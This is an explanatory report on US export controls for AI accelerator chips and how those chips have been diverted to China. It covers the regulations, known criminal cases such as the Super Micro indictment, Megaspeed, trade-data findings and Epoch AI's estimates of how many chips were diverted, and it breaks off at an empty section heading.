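# Preventing the diversion of advanced AI chips to China after export

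## What is controlled, who sells it and what counts as diversion

AI accelerators are processors built for the enormous number of multiplications needed to train and run AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the powerful ones, and since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send these to China. The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

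Large numbers of chips sold lawfully to buyers outside China have nevertheless ended up there. This is usually called diversion, which means moving a controlled chip from its approved buyer, place or use to an unapproved one. "Approved" includes sales that needed no licence, as long as the chip went to the destination listed in its papers.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) tied the first controls to China's military modernization, particularly military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of using civilian research and industry for military ends. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained the reasoning more fully. Foreign armed forces could use advanced AI to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and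 signals intelligence. Governments could use it to track their citizens. A model trained on chemical or biological data might also help people without expertise make weapons.

Part of the case for controlling hardware is that it is harder to move than an AI model. A model's design is often public or can be reverse engineered, and the trained model is a file that can be sent abroad over a network, while the cluster of chips that trained it fills a building. Leading developers have increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, so BIS reasoned that controlling where large clusters are built gives some control over who can build the most advanced models. The 2025 framework also tried to control model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), but BIS announced within months that it would not enforce the framework, and it withdrew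 the control on weights in November 2026.

The statute behind the EAR, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, and leadership can be cited as a reason to sell chips as well as to withhold them. BIS cited it in January 2026 when it opened a route for some fairly powerful chips to go to China under licence. An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center may therefore have been exported legally, and one has to know what permission it travelled under to tell whether it was diverted.

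### How a chip comes under control

A chip is controlled only if it is "subject to the EAR", which isn't obvious for most AI chips because they are made abroad. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's H100, for example, so a shipment can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if it was made directly with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment made that way.

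Then comes performance. The controlled chips have their own entry on the EAR's list, number 3A090, and the measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. For the H100 in its most powerful version, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The asterisk stands for "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a model's arithmetic and, according to Nvidia's description of the chip's design, doubles the standard rate. The EAR count the rate without it. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a German university's reference page for the machines it runs, gives the correction outright: halve the starred values. That leaves about 1,979, and the sum is

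1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The calculation gives the same answer with 16-bit operations, because the chip does half as many of them per second and each counts double, so a designer cannot lower the score by quoting the chip's speed for a different kind of arithmetic.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which an H100 exceeds more than three times over. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 also falls under the strictest control if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added this second test because buyers could otherwise have combined a larger number of small data-center chips. The 2023 rule also set up a lower tier for weaker chips, some of which exporters could ship after notifying BIS. It left out chips below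 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, which exempts many gaming cards.

The controls also cover computers that contain a controlled chip. This matters because the chips usually cross borders in servers that hold four or eight of them.

### The rules in order

Whether a particular shipment needed a licence depends on its date. The main steps are these:

- October 2022: BIS imposed the first controls on advanced computing chips, and on computers containing them, with China as the target.
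- October 2023: BIS adopted TPP as its measure, extended the licence requirement to a wider group of countries from which it feared diversion, and added the headquarters rule.
- January 2025: the diffusion framework set out a licence requirement for every destination in the world, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence for China to case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions.
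- November 2026: a rule in force since 19 November, which the law firm behind Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) has analysed, repealed most of the diffusion framework, brought data centers serving Chinese companies under a licence requirement, and added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion.

For example, a server bound for a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia needed no licence in 2024 but needs one in December 2026.

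The headquarters rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is based in Macau or a "D:5" country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are delivered. D:5 is the EAR's group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS wrote the rule after press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. Without it, a Chinese cloud company could have equipped a data center in Singapore and trained its models there. In the 2023 text, the requirement applied when the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were destined for such a company.

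The diffusion framework then moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into its own section on worldwide licensing. When BIS said it would not enforce the framework, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed with it. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the confusion as industry-wide. It lasted a year, until BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied since November 2023 and still did, for every destination outside the United States. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement covers servers as well as bare chips.

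The May guidance allowed bona fide data center operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to keep using, storing and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice. It therefore did not by itself force the shutdown of machines that had reached Chinese-owned data centers abroad while the trade was unsure of the rule. For new sales, exporters cannot rely on the delivery address alone. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, advises them to trace who ultimately owns each customer, wherever it operates.

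### From the designer to the data center

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy complete machines from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and others buy through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, seldom sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

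At each sale the legal title to the hardware passes to a new owner, at whatever moment the contract fixes. The hardware itself may move earlier, later or not at all. In a sale that goes through every link, the two usually run like this:

| Transaction | Owner afterwards | Who has the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Designer sells to server maker | Server maker | Chip factories, then the server maker's plant |
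| Server maker sells to distributor | Distributor | A carrier, then a warehouse |
| Distributor sells to reseller | Reseller | Often the same warehouse |
| Reseller sells to end customer | End customer | A carrier, then the customer's data center or one where it rents space |
| End customer rents out computing power | End customer, as before | The same data center |

A reseller can thus own servers it has never seen while a freight forwarder holds them, which makes the servers hard to track. A sales ledger can list each successive owner accurately without showing where the servers are. A shipping record shows that they were delivered on a certain day, but they can be moved again the next day. The chip designer may have no dealings with the final customer.

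Controls under the EAR depend more on where an item goes, who receives it and what it is used for than on who holds title. The regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change of end user or end use, so a chip can pass from its approved user to another without being moved.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

A Chinese company that buys H200s from the United States under a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has bought them lawfully. The H100, with a total processing performance of 15,832, also falls below the new ceiling. But the relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a dealer in Singapore wants to send the same model on to Shanghai, or sell it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence. An inspector in Shanghai would therefore need serial numbers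 and licence papers to tell a lawfully exported chip from a diverted one of the same model.

Diversion in the narrowest sense begins with a legitimate sale. Suppose a data center operator in Thailand bought servers in 2024 and installed them for its own use, then ran short of money a year later and sold them to a broker who shipped them to China. The violation came only with the later sale, so a check on the operator in 2024 would have found nothing wrong.

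A sale to a false buyer is fraudulent from the start. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarizes a US indictment of November 2025 against four people who allegedly bought controlled chips through Janford Realtor, LLC, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. According to the indictment, they drew up fake contracts that named users in Malaysia and Thailand, and sent the chips to China. BIS and prosecutors call this diversion too, although strictly there was no genuine approved user for the chips to be diverted from. Unlike in the Thai example, a careful seller could have found a warning sign before shipping, because a property company was ordering AI chips.

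In remote use, an engineer in Beijing logs in to a machine in Malaysia and trains a model on it, while the chip stays where it is, with its owner. The headquarters rule required a licence to supply a Chinese company with that machine in Malaysia, but the EAR had no general licence requirement for renting the company time on it. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, complained that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Since 19 November 2026, supplying chips to a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies has required a licence, so remote use may now be lawful or unlawful depending on its scale and on what BIS has permitted. Morrison Foerster considers this rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

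People debating how much computing power China has obtained often add these four together. That may be right for measuring China's capacity, but it is misleading for judging enforcement, because a licensed sale is not an enforcement failure and lawful rental is at most a gap in the rules.

### Why the law reaches further than the officers

Most diversion happens abroad, between non-American companies. US law still applies to them because it attaches to the item. US agencies summarize this as "the law follows the goods" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald). The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate reexports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports, and the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to chips that were never in the United States. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who sells an H100 to a buyer in Shenzhen without a licence violates the EAR, even if the sale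 is legal under Malaysian law.

Once a distributor or reseller has sold the chips on, Nvidia and the server maker are liable for what follows only if they had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert them. "Knowledge" is broad here, because warning signs in a transaction oblige the seller to ask questions, and a seller may not protect itself by avoiding the answers. Even so, the party most clearly at fault will often be the last one to handle the goods, quite possibly a small foreign firm little known in Washington.

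BIS can impose a civil penalty on such a firm on its own authority. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, though an arrest abroad generally has to wait for extradition or for the accused to travel. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that in some circumstances, such as the training of AI models that could support Chinese military intelligence, BIS can list a company even if no one has broken an export rule. A company that hopes to keep buying American technology has reason to fear being listed, but a front company set up to buy for a hidden customer and then disappear has very little.

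Even with these powers, American officers need a company's consent or its government's help to count servers in its warehouse abroad or inspect its books. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracking chips through paperwork is practical mainly for checking what American companies and their overseas subsidiaries sell directly. Beyond the first resale, the records are held by foreign firms, and BIS may have no way to get them.

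## How chips leave an approved sale: the routes shown by known cases

Prosecutors, journalists and researchers have documented several routes by which controlled chips were diverted from approved sales, but the strength of their evidence varies. A guilty plea is an admission in court that results in a conviction. An indictment is an accusation approved by a grand jury that has heard only from the prosecution. Customs and procurement records can show that a chip reached a country without showing how it got there or whether anyone broke the law.

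Prosecuted cases are also an unrepresentative sample of diversion. American prosecutors find it easiest to charge people who live in the United States, work for American companies or pay through American banks. The Thai data center operator imagined earlier, who sells used servers to a broker a year after a genuine purchase, does none of those things. None of the criminal cases below involves such a resale, and in all of them the buyer or the stated destination was allegedly false from the start. Genuine buyers may seldom resell to China, or such resales may rarely reach an American court.

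### A foreign company in place of the real buyer

The largest case centers on Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Most of what follows comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's press release announcing the charges, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but the company confirmed its connection to the case the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant.

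Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in that company's name. The court papers call it Company-1. The servers then moved in four steps:

1. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan.
2. From Taiwan they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia.
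3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to China.

Company-1 declared itself the end user, and its executives and the defendants allegedly produced false records and correspondence to support this. Neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had a licence to send the servers to China. If the first sale needed no licence because of Company-1's location and ownership, BIS would have had no application to examine, and the only checks before the servers left would have been the manufacturer's own.

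Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give this as the amount diverted, but in March 2026 prosecutors specified a smaller sum, at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Exporters at that time still expected the diffusion framework's worldwide licence requirement to take effect, which may explain the hurry. By December 2026, prosecutors were applying the larger figure to the diversion itself. *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the current indictment accuses the two former employees of helping to divert "over approximately $2.5 billion" worth of servers.

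As Company-1's purchases grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's account of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of controlling access during audits with the help of Company-1's executives, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases for data center space.

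The leases were meant to show where the buyer would run the servers, which any seller should ask a little-known company that orders on this scale. Servers need floor space, cooling and a lot of electricity. If a company has bought far more servers than it can run, the surplus is either in storage or somewhere else.

Company-1 claimed that its servers were in storage, so the auditors visited in August 2025 to check. The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummies, non-working replicas of the manufacturer's servers, for the visit. Prosecutors say that the scheme used thousands of these dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. When the Commerce Department did its own inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the dummies after moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work, and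 prosecutors published stills from the footage when they announced the charges three months later.

If these allegations are right, four checks failed for much the same reason. People who wanted the sale to go through supplied the end-user statement, the lease and the stickers on the boxes, and they also chose the auditor. One of them sat on the manufacturer's board. Comparing the stickers with a list of serial numbers would not have exposed the fraud, because the numbers would have matched. Detecting it required evidence that the conspirators did not control, such as proof that the machines worked.

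#### What the court has established so far

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists four counts: conspiracy to violate the export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The indictment alleged that the scheme began in about October 2023, the month BIS extended the controls, and that Sun lied to the Commerce Department's officer during the December inspection. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it does not convict the others. After the plea, Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reported that Liaw denies the charges.

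On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced the earlier one and added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), also named a hidden customer for the first time: Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Shao as an electronics executive who worked on Megaspeed's behalf.

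Shao allegedly used his own companies as a front to hide the orders' links to Megaspeed and to customers in China. The Justice Department says one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). According to Ehsan, prosecutors say that Shao paid for servers and coordinated shipments, and that the buyers included a technology conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

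| Person | Role according to prosecutors | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Co-founder who arranged the orders | Denies the charges; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Manager in Taiwan who arranged orders and obstructed audits | Charged; at large |
| Sun | Broker who helped stage the dummy servers | Convicted on a guilty plea |
| Shao | Executive who paid for servers and coordinated shipments | Charged; at large |

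No jury has yet heard the evidence. Liaw's trial is set for March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). It had been due in November 2026 but was postponed after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might be relevant to the defence.

Super Micro presents itself as a victim of the deception. It ended Sun's contract and cut ties with the other two, and Liaw resigned from the board. The independent directors opened an investigation with outside lawyers and accountants. In reply to the December indictment, the company said it had blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Megaspeed "was never a customer or end user". Its outside investigation found no sales of controlled products to known restricted parties.

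Super Micro's defence and the allegations could both be true. Prosecutors do not say that Megaspeed ordered in its own name, and a hidden customer would not appear among Super Micro's known customers. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China two to three months after Super Micro blocked Megaspeed. Ehsan points out that the defence covers Megaspeed only as a direct buyer and does not address how servers could have left through a pass-through company.

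### Buyers inside the United States

A sale between two companies in the United States is not an export and needs no export licence. The seller therefore has less reason to ask about foreign destinations, and a smuggler who buys the chips can then act as the exporter. A smuggler who owns the exporting company also avoids the kind of compliance department that the conspirators in the Super Micro case had to deceive.

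Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025, has produced convictions for chip smuggling. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025, when the court papers were still under seal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others exported or attempted to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

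The word "attempted" matters because the $160 million is the size of the whole scheme, and the chips that reached China were probably worth less. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, summarized the plea agreement as saying that Hao Global sold $160 million worth of chips to Chinese businesses, but some of those chips may not have been delivered. The authorities seized Nvidia products and cash worth $50 million, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025).

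The smugglers obtained the chips by lying to the seller about the chips' destination. FEDagent's *Law Enforcement Busts $160M AI Chip Smuggling Ring Sending Nvidia Tech*, a news report for federal law enforcement staff, describes shell companies, false paperwork and labels bearing an invented brand. The labels hid what was in the boxes from anyone who handled them later.

MLex also reports $50 million in wire transfers from China. A bank could see the transfers but would not necessarily know what they paid for. The firms that sold the chips dealt with an American customer, and an officer at the port would have seen boxes of an unfamiliar make. Before the investigation, nobody outside the scheme was well placed to connect these facts. The court record includes affidavits from BIS investigators, so the agency that writes the rules also helped build this case.

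Around the time of the announcement, federal officers also arrested the owner of a New York technology company and a Canadian executive. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, but these two have only been accused. The relaxed licensing policy of January 2026 does not legalize earlier shipments made without a licence.

In the similar Janford Realtor case of November 2025, a Florida property company allegedly served as the buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* states that all four defendants lived in the United States and that two were American citizens.

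The third case involved an approach to a Californian computer hardware company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* names three people whom prosecutors charged in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. They allegedly "sought" chips worth millions of dollars. The allegation concerns a plan to obtain and ship chips, so the sum doesn't belong in a count of chips in China.

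Southeast Asia was the declared destination in the Florida case and the planned transit point in the California case. Shipments there were plausible because the region was building many data centers, and a rule that treated every order for Thailand as suspect would mostly have blocked legitimate orders. The property company's involvement was a much more specific warning sign.

### A cloud provider with more chips than anyone has found

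Megaspeed attracted attention well before the Justice Department named it. The company, founded in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. One of its customers is the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online, which summarized a Bloomberg investigation. American rules allowed that kind of rental at the time. The suspicion is that some of the chips are not actually in those data centers.

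Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to count Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* reports that Bloomberg found at least $4.6 billion worth, containing 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells as AI accelerators), between the company's launch and November 2025. More than half, or at least 68,000, were Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100 and H200. Nvidia's staff saw a few thousand when they visited the company's data centers.

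Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reads Bloomberg as insinuating that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Such a shortfall could have an innocent explanation. Nvidia's staff may not have visited every site, and new servers can wait a long time for a building or a power connection. But most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg reported on them, and a rental company earns nothing from servers it hasn't installed. An inventory by serial number, covering warehouses as well as data centers, would show how many chips are actually missing.

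A separate question is whether Megaspeed was allowed to buy the chips at all. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a web of ultimate beneficial owners (the people who really own a company, whoever's name is on the register) who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed had a parent company based in China, the headquarters rule would have required a licence for sales to it from November 2023 on, even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. Individual shareholders with Chinese connections would not trigger that rule by themselves. The possible ties are therefore a reason to investigate, but they do not show a violation.

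Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June. Yet Bloomberg's customs records include another batch of Blackwells late in the year. Megaspeed may have ordered these before June or bought them from someone else. Either way, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not immediately stop the supply. This is unsurprising, because distributors, resellers and server makers also sell the chips.

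The servers in the December 2026 indictment may not account for the chips missing from the data centers. Prosecutors allege that Shao's companies placed orders on Megaspeed's behalf so that its name would not appear. Customs records would not list servers bought that way as Megaspeed's imports, so those servers could be in addition to the 136,000. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. Nvidia has not been charged either, and says it is cooperating with the investigation.

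Diversion by a large cloud provider is hard for any seller to detect. A front company with no premises may look odd to someone who checks, but Megaspeed had data centers, paying customers and a reason to buy tens of thousands of chips. A visit to one of its sites would have found servers in use. Only comparing its total purchases with its total installed capacity could have raised suspicion, and that requires someone to add up purchases made through several sellers. Journalists did this with customs records after the chips had arrived.

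### Small consignments through third countries

Diversion also happens on a much smaller scale than in the billion-dollar cases. C4ADS searched trade data for ordinary commercial shipments and found 50 consignments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that had passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 each on average. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the price in the university purchases that C4ADS examined, an average consignment would hold about nine chips, little more than one eight-chip server. The real number will vary with the model.

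C4ADS counted only chips that the trade records mentioned explicitly, so outside researchers could find these shipments, whereas the Gatekeeper smugglers relabelled their goods. Local customs officers may have had no reason to intervene if their own country's law allowed the reexport. Sending chips through Hong Kong does not avoid the American licence requirement, which applies there too.

The trade records do not show whether the original buyers were honest. Some consignments may have come from dealers who bought for the local market and then found a better price in Hong Kong, which would be diversion in the narrow sense. Others may have been meant for China from the start.

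In both cases the weak point is the intermediary. BIS has described warning signs that resellers and distributors should look for, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement gaps remain. It calls for stronger verification of intermediaries, enforced consistently. It also recommends that BIS work with governments in the region, particularly in Southeast Asia, to find and disrupt Chinese purchasing through third parties.

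### Purchases by Chinese universities

Chinese universities are among the final buyers. They publish many of their purchases, so their records show who ended up with the chips, though seldom how the chips reached them. C4ADS found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies that C4ADS calls uncredentialed supplied the chips as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

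Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. C4ADS thinks its findings, including these, almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips, because it looked at six months of government records and counted only chips the documents named. The sample is also biased because private companies do not have to publish their purchases in the same way, so such a search could miss a technology company that bought a thousand times as many chips.

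Other searches of public records have found the same pattern. Reuters identified four universities that bought Super Micro servers with restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Two are known for military research. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a machine with eight A100s in July 2025. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026. Several of the suppliers also dealt with military organizations or companies on the Entity List.

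The Harbin purchase came two months after the alleged $510 million surge in Super Micro servers, and Tom's Hardware asked whether the universities were the customers behind that scheme. The chips in the Harbin purchase do not support that connection, because the machine contained A100s, an older chip, while the indictment concerns B200s, H100s and H200s.

An A100 purchase in 2025 is weak evidence of recent diversion, because Nvidia sold the chip in China before October 2022, when no licence was required, and a dealer could have kept or bought back one from that period. The RTX 5090, a gaming card powerful enough to come under the controls, is better evidence because Nvidia released it only in 2025. Some chips bought after January 2026 might also have entered China lawfully under the new licensing policy.

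Public purchases of controlled chips have continued for most of the time the controls have been in force. In August 2024 C4ADS helped the *New York Times* search more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Some of the organizations in the documents were already on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernization. Award notices appear after the opportunities for screening and inspection have passed. The machine's serial number is still useful, if anyone can obtain it, because the manufacturer's records could link it to the first buyer.

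### Which safeguard should have stopped each route

A single chip can take more than one of these routes. It may go from a front company in Texas to a dealer in Malaysia and then to a university in Harbin, and so appear in three kinds of record. The table separates the routes by the point at which someone had the best chance to intervene. Know-your-customer checks, in which a seller looks into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product, appear more than once because they range from reading a form to counting a customer's power connections.

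| Route | Example and standing | Safeguard that should have stopped it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company stands in for the buyer | Super Micro: one guilty plea, three people charged | Know-your-customer checks, then physical inspection | Insiders allegedly got holds lifted, supplied false leases and staged dummy servers |
| Buyer inside the United States exports the chips | Gatekeeper: Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty | The seller's questions about end use, then export checks at the border | The buyer lied about the destination and the smugglers relabelled the chips |
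| Unlikely company buys for a hidden customer | Janford Realtor: four people charged | Know-your-customer checks on the buyer and on the users it names | A property company allegedly obtained chips with fake contracts |
| Cloud provider imports more than it installs | Megaspeed: unexplained gap in the count; company not charged | Ownership checks and a full inventory against total purchases | Site visits found only a few thousand of the Blackwell chips |
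| Intermediaries reexport small consignments | 50 shipments in trade data; inferred from records | Verification of resellers, with help from local customs | US law applied, but local officers may have had no duty to enforce it |
| Chinese suppliers sell to universities | 56 chips in procurement records; origin mostly unknown | Tracing by serial number to the first sale | The chips had already passed every earlier check |

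## Estimating how many chips are diverted

Nobody has counted the chips diverted to China, so any total has to be inferred from the diversion that has been detected. Smugglers hide the chips, and BIS reportedly can do little investigating inside the country. The university contracts and trade records in C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) cover about $15 million worth of chips, far less than the billions of dollars involved in the criminal cases.

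The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), is that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. An A100 counts as about a third of one, and a B200 as about two and a half.

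A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch estimated the flow at each of these two points and combined the estimates. Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeats a calculation many thousands of times, each time picking a random value for every uncertain input from a range the researchers think plausible. The spread of the results gives the interval.

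### From known cases to a total

The diversion calculation starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch left out attempts known to have failed. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so about nine-tenths of the total comes from two cases that no jury has heard. For Hao Global, Epoch counts only the 1,776 H100s that, on its reading of the plea deal, reached China. The full $160 million in that case would have bought about three times as many at $30,000 each.

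Allegations can be false or exaggerated, and chips that left an approved buyer may have ended up somewhere other than China. Epoch therefore gives each case its own range. For Super Micro, the range is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers, because prosecutors say most of the servers went to China but in March 2026 gave a value for only some of them. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) supports the upper half of that range. It reports that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity to run them, while all of Thailand has a few hundred. Epoch then makes a general deduction for inaccurate reporting, with a middle assumption that 80% of what was reported is right.

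The range for Megaspeed is zero to 50,000 chips because Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 imported chips. Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. If so, the Megaspeed entry should be close to zero, which would cut the diversion estimate by over a quarter, using the midpoint of each range. But Grunewald notes that Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, two of which denied having any of Megaspeed's servers.

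The last step is to allow for diversion that no journalist or investigator has noticed:

total diverted = diversion that came to light ÷ share of diversion that comes to light

Epoch's middle assumption for that share, the detection rate, is about 25%. Its medians imply that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts. Holding that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives these totals:

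| Detection rate | Total diverted (H100-equivalents) | Of which undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 1,170,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 | 390,000 |
| 80% | 162,500 | 32,500 |

Estimates based on the same court papers and news reports thus differ by a factor of eight. If the lowest total in the table is right, investigators have already found most of the trade and mainly need to finish their cases, but if the highest is right, they have found only a small part of it.

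No one can measure the detection rate directly, because that would require knowing the total number of smuggled chips. Epoch instead based its estimate on detection rates for other kinds of wrongdoing, about 25% for tax evasion and about 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch reasons that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because it leaves a financial trail, and because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. The analogy is reasonable but loose, and Epoch gives two different ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote.

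Detection in this sense includes finding out years later, which is different from stopping the goods in transit. In October 2026, AP's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) described servers falsely declared as electric components. At the price per unit of computing power in Epoch's Super Micro entry, that shipment would hold about 700 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the estimated total.

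New cases can be hard to interpret with this method. According to Grunewald, two people told The Information, a technology news site, that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more chips than Epoch's whole database contains. It might mean that the total is larger than Epoch estimated, or that part of the undetected three-quarters has now been detected, in which case the detection rate should go up and the total could stay the same. It is also unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed itself bought, and the company denies smuggling any.

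### Counting from the sellers' side

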